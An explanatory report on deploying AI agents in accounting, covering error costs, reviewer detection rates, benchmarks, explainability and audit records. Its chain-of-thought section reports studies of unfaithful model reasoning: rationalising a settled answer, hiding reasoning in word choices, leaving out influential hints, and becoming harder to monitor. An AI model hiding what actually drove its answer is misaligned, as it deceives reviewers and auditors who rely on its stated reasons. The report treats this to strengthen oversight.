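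Scoring errors by their cost can also change which system looks better. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated accounts and tax filings for imaginary Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. They charged each checking system for the errors it missed, based on legal fines and an assumed chance of a tax audit, and charged 250 reais of professional time for every false alarm. In one comparison, adding an AI agent to a strong set of fixed rules raised the cost in 45 of the 54 cases where it made a difference, but lowered the average cost by 679 reais.

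The agent contributed 9 real findings and 123 false alarms. In most cases it only wasted an accountant's time, but in a few it caught something expensive. The result is exploratory, and the difference in average cost could be due to chance. That difference would also disappear if a false alarm cost more than about 581 reais, so a company that adds a checking tool should count the hours its staff spend on false alarms.

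The formula for remaining errors doesn't account for whether the errors are related. COSO warns that generative AI can scale errors as easily as efficiency, and wants controls that stop small errors from becoming systemic. Suppose that after a vendor's update, the agent starts to record refundable pallet deposits as packaging costs. It does this on 3,000 invoices with an average deposit of $400, which overstates costs by $1.2 million. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but these all go in the same direction. A clean sample from the previous month would not reveal the problem, because the agent processed those invoices before the update.

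Even with a low error rate, a system can repeat the same mistake many times. At 240,000 entries a year, a 1 percent error rate means 2,400 wrong entries, and all of them could come from a single error in how the system treats one group of suppliers.

Repeated mistakes are likely to appear even in a small sample. When 3,000 of 20,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. But a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors on average may catch every error of one kind and none of another. If the reviewer doesn't know that the deposits are refundable, they will approve all 3,000 wrong entries. With that knowledge, they can correct them all after seeing one, if they ask why it was wrong and search for others like it.

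### Why a better system leaves harder errors

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, they miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one. They tend to stop each search sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a target. This can happen without automation bias, because the effect can occur even when nobody has suggested an answer. Comparing an invoice with a delivery record is a different task from scanning an image, so the size of the effect in accounting is uncertain.

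In the example, 940 of the 1,000 entries in the queue are correct, and the reviewer spends 47 of the 50 hours confirming them. Suppose the vendor improves the agent until only 0.1 percent of its entries are wrong, or 20 a month, and 12 of those reach the queue. If the reviewer still caught 70 percent of those 12, about 12 errors would remain in the ledger. If the catch rate fell to 40 percent, about 15 would remain, and the reviewer would find about one error every ten hours.

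The company should still prefer the more accurate agent, since 15 errors are far better than 58, but it should stop assuming that its reviewers catch 70 percent. Confidence-based routing may help because it concentrates the errors in the review queue. In the original example, 6 percent of the queue was wrong, compared with 0.5 percent of all entries.

The remaining errors are also harder to recognize. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. The 12 Claude and GPT agents got the final calculations wrong on fewer tasks than eight agents from other developers. Of their failures, 85 percent came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment and 13 percent from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 52 and 47 percent for the other eight agents. A misread instruction can produce a spreadsheet that looks normal, while a broken formula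 often produces an error message or an absurd total.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested models on preparing journal entries for crypto-asset transactions. On the best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8 percent of the time. Most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts or missing lines. A reviewer who checks only that the entry balances and that the amount matches the source document would miss many of these errors.

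*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reconciled a law firm's list of costs advanced to clients with the firm's ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, and the model reported that they agreed. It had missed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees, which the firm had recorded as an expense instead of an advance to a client. The model never opened the document that explained the correct treatment. A reviewer who only compared the two balances would have missed the error too.

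Ordinary software can remove some of the simpler errors before a person starts reviewing. In *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), six models prepared journal entries from bundles of documents and then reported a balance sheet. For four of them, the reported balance sheet was exactly right 26 to 41 percentage points less often than the one produced by adding up their own entries, a step that a fixed program can do perfectly.

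When the researchers ran such a program and told three models which of their totals disagreed, the share of exact balance sheets rose by at least 30 percentage points. But smaller models became worse at noticing that the documents contradicted each other. The models were not the newest of 2026, but the trade-off is still worth testing for, because an agent that tries to make its totals agree may overlook a reason they shouldn't.

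### Errors that carry forward

The closing balances for March are the opening balances for April, so an uncorrected error in one month's balances carries into the next. Some errors correct themselves over time. If the agent records a March cost in April, both months are wrong but their total is right. A duplicate invoice, however, stays in trade payables until somebody finds it or pays it. A wrong classification can spread if the agent looks up how it last treated a supplier and repeats it.

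If 58 errors get past review every month and nobody finds them later, the ledger contains 696 after a year. Reconciliations and supplier complaints will usually uncover some. If they clear a quarter of the outstanding errors each month, the total levels off at 232, because a quarter of 232 is 58, the number of new errors each month.

In an early test of this problem in 2025, Penrose, an AI accounting vendor, gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close the books each month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's researchers. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of those a human accountant had calculated. Later, balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions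 before they had understood the source data, and then struggled to correct their mistakes.

The Penrose test covered one company, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested, so its results are now of historical interest. Its design is still useful because the test continued past the first month, when the models still looked ready.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Models have improved quickly on single-month tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave four simplified month-end tasks to 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. Working without AI, the accountants scored an average of about 37 percent, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers.

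This complicates the idea that people can check an agent by redoing its work. On tasks like these, when an accountant and the agent disagreed, the accountant would usually be wrong. Reviewers may do better by tracing particular figures to their sources than by recalculating everything. However, the comparison was hard on the accountants because they had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, and one overlooked number could ruin a score.

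Agents do less well on the full APEX-Accounting tasks, which require them to find their own evidence among a company's files. In July 2026, the best model met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, and 93 of the 160 tasks were never fully solved by any model. Benchek and colleagues chose these tasks because earlier models scored low on them, so the figures do not give the error rate of an agent matching routine invoices.

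Scores have risen since July, but they aren't directly comparable because the current version of the benchmark has 100 tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about one point behind, well within the margin of error. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books", because even the best agents fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

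APEX-Accounting freezes each company at one month-end, so it cannot show whether a model's mistakes in March make its April close worse. No published test seems to have had 2026 models close a company's books for a year. A company could run one by having an agent close last year's months in order, on a copy of the ledger, and comparing the balances with the audited accounts.

The closest recent evidence is about long jobs within a single run. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had seven open-weight models repeat simple operations, such as adding numbers or sorting codes, on every record in a document. As the documents became 32 times longer, average accuracy fell by 62.8 percent. The accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91 to 55 percent, and it completed 41 of the 240 longest documents without an error.

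The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning as far as possible, and the models had to write out every answer themselves. An agent that hands the arithmetic to ordinary software should do much better. The test still revealed an error that is easy to miss in accounting. When records had no identification numbers, a model that skipped one could match every later answer to the wrong record. In a ledger, a long run of correct amounts would be posted to the wrong suppliers. Willette and colleagues recommend giving every record a stable number and splitting long jobs into small batches. A person can also stop the agent between batches to check its work.

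### How long a mistake can still be corrected

How much harm an error does depends partly on how soon somebody finds it. COSO advises companies to choose controls by considering the effect of a possible error, how quickly the harm can spread and how hard the error is to detect.

Citibank could not reverse its payment once the money had left the bank, but an accountant can reverse an internal journal entry at any time before the company publishes its accounts. Before the correction, managers may have used the wrong figures to set prices or order stock. After publication, the company may have to issue corrected accounts.

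Suppose an agent picks up the wrong bank details for several suppliers and pays 30 of their invoices a day, at an average of $12,000 each. That sends $360,000 a day to the wrong accounts. If a person reads the payment report once a week, $1.8 million can leave over five working days before even a perfectly accurate reviewer notices. A daily check would limit the loss to $360,000.

A company can delay the irreversible step without slowing the rest of the work. If the agent posts an invoice on March 28 and payment is due on April 27, the reviewer can stop a wrong payment until the money leaves, though any error in the entry must be corrected sooner for the March accounts. The review queue should therefore rank invoices by payment date as well as confidence score. An uncertain invoice due tomorrow should come before a slightly more uncertain one due next month.

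The timing of the work matters too. A queue of 1,000 entries takes two and a half hours a day to review if it is spread evenly over 20 working days. If 400 of those entries arrive in the last three days of the close, reviewing them takes nearly seven hours a day, while the same people are also reviewing estimates. A company that plans for the monthly average will have too few reviewers when there is the least time left to correct errors.

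Even reversible entries take time to correct if nobody knows which ones are wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* recommends that companies keep human review and a way to roll back entries in any live system, however well the model scores. If the company labels each entry with its batch and the version of the agent that posted it, an accountant can find the 3,000 pallet deposits and reverse them together. Without those labels, somebody has to search the ledger for them before the deadline for publishing the accounts.

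## Transparency and explainability: what reasons can give a reviewer

An accountant who finds a refundable pallet deposit among the packaging costs can correct that entry by reading the supplier's contract. Finding the other 2,999 errors is easier if the accountant knows why the agent made the mistake. The two tasks require different kinds of reasons, but people often call both kinds "transparency" or "explainability", and they also use those words for two other things.

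| | Question it answers | Example for the estimate of unpaid customer debts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did the company use AI? | An AI agent drafted this estimate |
| General description | How does the system usually work? | The agent sorts debts by age and applies a loss rate to each group |
| Explanation | What produced this output? | The rate for one customer is 40 percent mainly because its payment is so late |
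| Justification | Why is this output right under the accounting rules? | The company's past losses and current conditions support a rate of 40 percent |

Strictly speaking, explainability refers to the third row, which is how far people can get accurate and usable reasons for a particular output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes it from interpretability, which is how far people can understand a model's inner workings. Usage varies, and the US standards agency NIST defines the two words nearly the other way round.

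### What investors learn from disclosure

Disclosure mainly serves investors. According to Gunderson Dettmer, an SEC advisory committee found companies' reporting on AI "uneven and inconsistent" and wanted them to define the term, describe their boards' oversight of AI, and report any material effects separately. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rejected the proposal in December 2025, saying that existing rules already require companies to report AI use if it is material. "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, remains an SEC enforcement target, according to the lawyer Donohue (2026).

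*Your Precocious Intern*, by Falcon Windsor and Insig AI, draws on research with 40 listed companies and five British institutional investors. The investors were keen to know how companies use generative AI in their reports but disagreed about whether disclosure is useful. The two firms, which sell reporting services, recommend that companies describe their AI policy and name the parts of the report that AI did not write, such as opinions and forecasts.

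Most large companies could now truthfully write that their finance department uses AI, but an investor could not tell from this whether the accounts are reliable. The investor would learn more from seeing how far off the company's past estimates of unpaid debts were.

### A repair or a new asset

Suppose the agent records a $48,000 invoice for "overhaul of line 2" as a repair. Companies generally treat the cost of keeping a machine running as an expense of the current period, but if the work improves the machine or extends its life, they generally record it as an asset and spread the cost over several years. The controller has to decide which treatment applies to the overhaul.

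A label reading "AI-generated" doesn't help the controller check the entry, and neither does a general description of the agent, which is the same for every entry. An accurate explanation might be that the agent chose "repairs" because the engineering firm's last 14 invoices were all for repairs, but the controller still wouldn't know whether this one was. The work order shows that the engineers replaced worn belts and that the machine's capacity and expected life are unchanged. The entry is therefore correct, although the agent never opened the work order.

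To review a single entry, the controller mainly needs a justification and the documents behind it. The explanation matters when the controller has to consider other entries. An agent that classifies invoices by the supplier's history will probably record that supplier's next invoice as a repair too, even if it is for a new machine. If the agent posts most of its entries without review, the controller should want to know that it works this way, even when the entry at hand is correct.

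### Where the 40 percent came from

No work order can show whether the 40 percent loss rate that the agent's draft applies to the $500,000 of oldest debts is right. Suppose a predictive model supplied the rate for each customer and the agent wrote the paragraph defending it.

A feature-attribution method assigns each of the model's inputs a share of the result. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. For a model with two inputs, the predictions for one customer might look like this:

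| Inputs available to the model | Predicted loss rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average for all customers) | 3% |
| How late the payment is | 23% |
| How far the customer's orders have fallen | 8% |
| Both | 40% |

Lateness adds 20 points if it is added first and 32 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 26 points. Falling orders add 5 points if added first and 17 if added second, so their share is 11. The two shares add up to 37 points, which is the whole rise from 3 to 40 percent. In practice, software usually can't remove an input, so it substitutes values from other customers and averages the results.

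The controller knows that lateness contributed most to the model's estimate, but not whether the customer is late. If a clerk credited the customer's February payment to somebody else's account, the attribution would be accurate even though the estimate was wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes in the data can drastically change the explanation, and that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

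Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change that would alter the result. For example, the rate might have been below 20 percent if the payment had been 60 days late instead of 100. A controller can check this by changing the date and rerunning the model.

Attribution takes much more computing when a language model makes the prediction. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, needed about 440 model runs to explain one prediction from 21 inputs. At that rate, explaining 20,000 entries a month would take about 8.8 million runs, so a company would have to reserve the method for a few large estimates.

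### Testing the agent's written reasons

The agent's paragraph might attribute the 40 percent rate to "historical losses and weakness among retail customers". This is easier to read than a list of attributions, and the controller can check it. If $1.2 million of debts reached this age over the past three years and customers never paid $420,000 of it, the historical loss rate is 35 percent. That rate supports $175,000 of the $200,000 expected loss, and the other $25,000 depends on the claim about retail customers.

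An auditor would still have to test three things:

- the data, by tracing a sample of debts to invoices and bank receipts to confirm how late they are;
- the assumptions, by asking whether the late customers really are retailers, and why weak retail sales justify five extra points and not two or ten;
- the method, since grouping debts by age may be a poor choice if one customer owes half of the oldest group.

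The auditor can also check what customers have since paid. If they have paid $300,000 of the $500,000 by the time the auditor finishes, the loss can reach $200,000 only if they pay nothing more. The bank statement showing those payments is better evidence of the likely loss than any explanation of the model.

None of these tests depends on whether the paragraph describes what really drove the figure. The controller can treat the paragraph as a set of claims to check, as COSO recommends for AI output in general. But it may leave out something the controller would want to know, such as that the agent had also read an email from the head of sales asking for a low figure.

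Some evidence from financial data suggests that such accounts are unreliable. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues asked four language models whether each input would raise a prediction, lower it or do neither, in tasks that included predicting bankruptcies and loan repayments. They compared the answers with SHAP values. When the models also had to give a reason, their answers agreed with SHAP for 29 to 57 percent of inputs on average, where guessing would give 33 percent. The models seemed to base their answers more on the inputs' names than on how they used the inputs. However, these were small models from 2024, the questions were about inputs in general rather than a particular company or loan, and SHAP is itself an imperfect measure.

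Some financial institutions now use a language model to turn SHAP values into prose for their staff. That could make the values easier to use, but *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that the prose may be plausible without accurately describing the model it explains.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The FRC suggests that an audit tool's output may include this reasoning, along with references to the information considered. The FRC's aim is to keep auditors from misinterpreting the output, which is a narrower purpose than checking whether it is right. In one of its examples, a tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarizes those it finds. An auditor who mistakes the result for a full summary of the contracts may miss other obligations. Reasoning that showed the tool had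 only looked for leases could prevent this.

The references are probably more useful than the reasoning, because an auditor can open a cited page and see what is on it. The chain of thought can show why the agent chose 40 percent only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then produce reasons for it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not reflect the computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices that a person would not notice.

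Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from about 40 to 90 percent across models, and was 54 percent overall for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. An email from the head of sales might influence a model in a similar way.

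Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A controller who reads only the agent's final answer may therefore be reading the less informative text. The exact rates depend on how the texts are classified. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

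The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, as Davies and Bearman recount. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's tests have found unfaithful reasoning to be less common, but not absent, in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. A finance department may also be unable to get the raw reasoning text, which developers have reasons to withhold because competitors could train on it.

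Even with the full text of a model's reasoning, a reviewer may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve math problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how the odds of the final answer changed. In one solution, two steps looked like routine self-checks, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of the correct answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

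### The case for asking anyway

Stated reasons still contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a slightly different question. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as health, income and staff turnover. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

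gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the gain is 20 percent, because errors fall from 20 to 16 percent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But for 5 to 15 percent of the question pairs, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were language models, so people might gain more or less.

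A controller can borrow the idea. If the agent's paragraph attributes five points of the loss rate to weakness in retail, the controller can change the customers' industry to health care on a copy of the data and run the estimate again. If the rate stays at 40 percent, retail weakness probably wasn't the reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between runs just as its answers do, so the test is worth repeating a few times. For the same reason, asking the agent in June why it chose a rate in March may only produce a new explanation, so the company should save the original reasons with its other logs.

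### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation can make a reviewer worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see how it calculated them, and the number of inputs varied. Those who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. However, participants who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

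Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and machine.

Neither experiment involved accountants or text from a modern language model, whose fluent prose might be even more persuasive. The memo explaining an inherited data test seemed to make auditors slightly more willing to follow up on the test's warning. But that warning deserved attention, so the result cannot show whether a memo would help auditors reject a bad warning.

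Until somebody runs the experiment with accountants, it seems safer to prefer reasons that the reviewer can check. If the reason is "35 percent of $1.2 million, from the write-off report for 2023 to 2025", the controller can open the report and see whether the figure is wrong. A reason like "consistent with historical losses" names no report or figure, which makes it easier to agree without checking.

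### When tests can stand in for reasons

Bank regulators have struggled with explainability longer than accountants have. In their guidelines, they generally expect a bank's managers and model validators to understand the models it uses. The requirements are stricter for riskier models, and a model that is hard to explain tends to be rated as riskier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the requirements for explanation are therefore strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

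Models bought from a vendor are harder for reviewers to understand. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, about half reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Guidelines in the United Arab Emirates treat an outside model as unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it, while Japanese guidelines accept validation based on the best available information.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks and insurers use a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, a firm would have to test repeatedly whether the outputs are stable, monitor them, and be ready to stop using the model quickly. They are more cautious about calculating provisions, which include a bank's estimate of unpaid debts, and suggest allowing such models there only to a limited degree, such as for certain types of exposure.

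The FRC takes a similar approach to audit tools. Audit firms usually can't examine a language model's training data or internal logic, but the FRC does not rule out using the model on those grounds. It says firms may have to rely more on testing the outputs.

A company could test its agent on the past 24 month-ends, giving it only the records available at each date, and compare its estimates with what customers later failed to pay. If the agent's estimates were off by 8 percent on average and the old method's by 15 percent, the company would have a good argument for the agent without knowing how it works. But consecutive months contain many of the same debts, so the results are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be. A language model may also have learned from its training data which customers later went bankrupt, in which case the test would overstate its accuracy.

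### A sale unlike any in the test

Even a fair test covers only the kinds of transactions the company chose to include. Suppose the company starts selling equipment on three-year installment plans in April, and by June customers owe $2 million on them. None of the installments is late, so the agent puts the whole amount in the "not yet due" group and applies the usual 0.5 percent, for an expected loss of $10,000. The agent's excellent 24-month record has no bearing on these sales because it includes no installment plans.

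A controller who asks for a justification would learn that the 0.5 percent comes from the company's past losses on debts that were not yet due. Those debts were all due within 30 days, but some of the new ones run for three years, which leaves more time for a default. If a reasonable loss rate for these longer debts were 6 percent, the expected loss would be $120,000, and the company would have understated it by $110,000.

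The FRC recommends testing edge cases and a diverse range of examples, but a company can't test for a kind of sale that nobody there has thought of, and an invented case has no actual losses to compare with the estimate. For the first few months of a new product, the company has little except reasons to go on, such as how other lenders' installment customers have behaved and how its own customers differ from those. The agent can draft that argument, but it could probably draft an equally fluent one for an estimate of 0.5 percent, so the controller has to look up the other lenders' losses before accepting either.

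## Auditability: reconstructing and testing what the system did

Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can later reconstruct and test what a system did. Suppose the controller accepts the agent's 0.5 percent loss rate on the installment plans in June, and the external auditor asks about it the following February. By then the controller may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model, so whether the auditor can still find out what happened depends on how auditable the system is.

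A system can be explainable without being auditable. If the agent gave the controller good reasons for the 0.5 percent in a chat window and nobody saved the conversation, the auditor has no record of them. A system can also be auditable without being explainable. If the company stored every file the agent opened and every figure it returned, the auditor can establish that the agent read the list of debts at 2:14 a.m. and applied 0.5 percent to all of them, though perhaps nobody can say why the model chose that rate.

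### Repeating, reconstructing and re-performing

To repeat a run, the auditor gives the same model the same inputs and checks whether it produces the same entry. If the software follows a fixed rule, this shows what it did. But a language model may answer differently the next time, and the vendor may no longer offer the old version. If the auditor repeats the overhaul invoice 20 times and the agent chooses "repairs" 17 times and "new machinery" three times, the results show that the agent classifies such invoices inconsistently, but not which documents it used in March.

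The auditor reconstructs the run from records the company's systems made at the time. These records can show what the agent read, which version was running and who approved the result, but not whether the entry is right.

Re-performing a task means doing it again by a different method, such as matching the invoice, purchase order and warehouse count by hand. This tests the entry itself and works even if the company kept no logs, as long as the source documents survive. COSO recommends that companies periodically re-perform automated reconciliations manually. Re-performance usually provides the best evidence for a single large entry.

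### What to keep for one entry

COSO uses "bill of materials", the manufacturing term for a list of a product's parts, to mean the record of an AI system's parts and activity. Where the system affects something significant, COSO wants this record to hold enough information for an investigation or audit. Its examples are logs of prompts and outputs, system messages, the model version, the model's parameters and any plugins. Elsewhere, COSO adds inputs, source references and confidence scores.

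A full record of a $12,000 packaging invoice that the agent posted without prior approval might contain the following, where a "tool call" is a request from the model to other software.

| What to keep | Example | What an auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice, order and warehouse count as the agent received them | Whether the documents supported the entry |
| Prompt | The standing instructions and the request for this task | What the company told the agent to do |
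| Model and configuration version | Version number, settings, and the posting limit and threshold that day | Which other entries came from the same setup |
| Tool calls | An order lookup at 2:14 a.m., an email to the warehouse at 2:15 | What the agent did outside the ledger |
| Output | The proposed accounts, amount and date, with any stated reasons | Whether other software altered the entry before posting |
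| Confidence | 97 percent, against a threshold of 95 | Why no person saw the entry first |
| Approver | Nobody at posting; the controller at month-end | Who accepted the entry, and when |
| Later changes | A reversal on April 9, with a name and a reason | Whether the ledger still shows what the agent posted |

The saved inputs have to be copies, because companies overwrite their master files. If a clerk corrects a customer's payment terms in April, an auditor who opens the file the following February sees the corrected terms and can't tell that the agent used the wrong ones.

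The agent should not write this record itself. Its statement that it checked the warehouse count is only a claim until the warehouse system's own record of the lookup confirms it. The surrounding software should store both the statement and the lookup record where neither the agent nor its operators can edit them.

Storage is rarely a good reason to keep less, since 20,000 entries a month at 50 kilobytes each take up only one gigabyte. Confidentiality is a better reason for care, because invoices and emails contain names and bank details. COSO also warns against documentation so extensive that it cancels the benefit of the tool. Software can collect nearly everything in the table automatically. People mainly have to write down why they overrode or changed something, and COSO wants that reason attached to the transaction. If management relies on the agent's output as evidence that a control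 works, someone must also record how the company chose its sample and resolved the exceptions, because no log will contain that information.

### A complete log of a review that never happened

If a controller approves 400 entries with one click, even a full record of each entry proves only that somebody used the controller's account, not that the controller understood any of the invoices.

More detailed logging mostly helps auditors detect that a review did not happen. If the controller opened none of the 400 invoices and approved the batch nine seconds after it appeared, the auditor can conclude that nobody reviewed it on that screen. If the log shows 40 invoices open for two minutes each, the controller may have read them or may have left them open while doing something else.

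Better evidence comes from the traces that real checking leaves, such as a query to a supplier, a corrected quantity or a search for similar invoices. A lack of such traces can suggest that no one checked. In the earlier example, the agent refers 1,000 entries a month to a person, and 60 of them are wrong. A controller who approved every entry for a year without changing any would have missed all 720 errors, and an auditor should doubt that any review took place, even if the approval records are in order.

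Companies can easily destroy this kind of evidence by letting the agent draft the reviewer's notes. A note reading "agreed to order and receipt, no exceptions" used to be some evidence that a person had at least looked at the entry, but it is much weaker evidence when software writes one for every entry.

### Why auditors could test an automated control once

An auditor can rely on a fixed rule, such as a 2 percent limit on differences from the purchase order, for the whole year after testing it and confirming that nobody changed it. The PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control also lets the auditor carry the result into later years, a practice called benchmarking, if the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes and access still work.

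This reasoning holds if the software treats identical cases identically and the same software ran throughout. With a language model, either condition may fail. Suppose the agent misreads one in 50 invoices of a certain format. A test of one such invoice has a 98 percent chance of missing the problem, and a test of 25 still has a 60 percent chance (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). The auditor therefore has to sample the agent's work as they would a clerk's.

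A sample also goes out of date when the model changes. If the auditor tests entries from January and the vendor updates the model at the end of May, the sample gives no direct evidence about the seven months that follow. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean entries, or about 15 hours of checking, so a company whose vendor updates the model six times a year would need about 90 hours a year to retest after every update.

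Running old entries with known answers through both versions takes less time. Say the old version gets 495 of 500 right and the new one gets 496. The new version may have fixed all five old errors and introduced four new ones, possibly all on pallet deposits, which the totals would not show. A person only has to examine the nine entries on which the versions disagree. COSO describes a similar process for a model that monitors expenses, in which people test the retrained model side by side with its predecessor, and the control owner and the reviewers both sign off before it goes live.

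Some vendors let customers stay on one model version for a while, which prevents silent model updates during that time. This doesn't make the output repeatable, and other parts of the system can still change. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy fell after the vendor updated the component that turns scanned pages into text. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours, but the faulty component could have been running for almost three months before it was caught.

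Auditors can keep the old approach for the parts of an agent that are still ordinary software. If a fixed program blocks every posting above $20,000, an auditor can test that limit once and rely on it while it stays unchanged. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, the auditor needs to test it repeatedly. Companies therefore have a reason to put their most important limits in code.

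### What a provider's assurance report leaves out

When the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company and its auditor usually depend on a report from the vendor's own auditor. In the United States, a SOC 1 report covers the controls at a service provider that matter to its customers' financial reporting. For a Type 1 report, the vendor's auditor assesses the design of those controls at one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. It makes sense for hundreds of customers to use the result of one examination.

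An accurate SOC 1 report may still give a customer little information about the agent. It may show that the vendor tested and approved every update, but not how often the agent misreads the customer's invoices. It can exclude the vendor's subcontractors, such as an AI developer that rents a language model to an accounting software vendor. It also depends on customers operating certain controls themselves, such as restricting who can change the confidence threshold. If the report's period ends on September 30, it doesn't cover a November update, even if the customer's year ends in December. Vendors also offer SOC 2 reports, but these cover matters such as security and confidentiality and don't replace a SOC 1.

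COSO lists independent validation among the ways to gain confidence in a model, especially where the risk is high. The FRC expects that an audit firm may still run its own tests for its intended use of the model, even with such assurance. A company can begin by checking whether the assurance report's description of the system mentions the model, its supplier, and how customers learn about updates. If it doesn't, the company can ask for notice of updates and access to the logs in its contract.

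### Certifying a tool for a particular job

Audit firms certify their software before letting teams use it, which means checking that it works as intended. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case, so a model that summarizes board minutes well still needs certification before it looks for leases in contracts. A firm that defines its use cases broadly has fewer certifications to do, but each requires more work. The same approach suits companies that prepare accounts, because they can test a defined task such as "matching packaging invoices under $20,000" but not "the finance agent" as a whole.

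Certification usually covers a tool's inputs, how its parts fit together and its outputs. A firm can evaluate prompts from its own library in advance, but not the prompts that auditors will write on the job, so a tool that gives staff more freedom to write their own may need more review afterward. In the FRC's example of summarizing minutes, the tool first divides them into segments with fixed identifiers, and the model must cite a segment for everything it includes. An auditor can then check any sentence in the summary against its source. If a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the ordinary procedure in full.

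The FRC sets no maximum error rate and leaves the tolerance to professional judgment, which should take account of how much people will review the output and what they will use it for. Reasons to recertify a tool include a different use, observed problems, new standards, the passage of time, and updates that materially alter performance. A firm has to test an update to find out whether it altered performance, so any update to the model should trigger at least a short test.

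### What belongs on the audit file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) covers what audit firms should document about AI tools. The firm can keep one central record of what a tool does, when to use it, why the firm trusts it, and when it approved and retired each version. The file for a particular audit then needs the version number, any special configuration, the data or prompts the team entered, why the tool suited this audit, and how the team used the output. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally, so that audit teams don't each have to write the same description.

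The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC warns that too much documentation takes time away from better work. If auditors use a language model for research and check everything against the cited sources, they may need to record less about the model. If a vendor updates its tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable.

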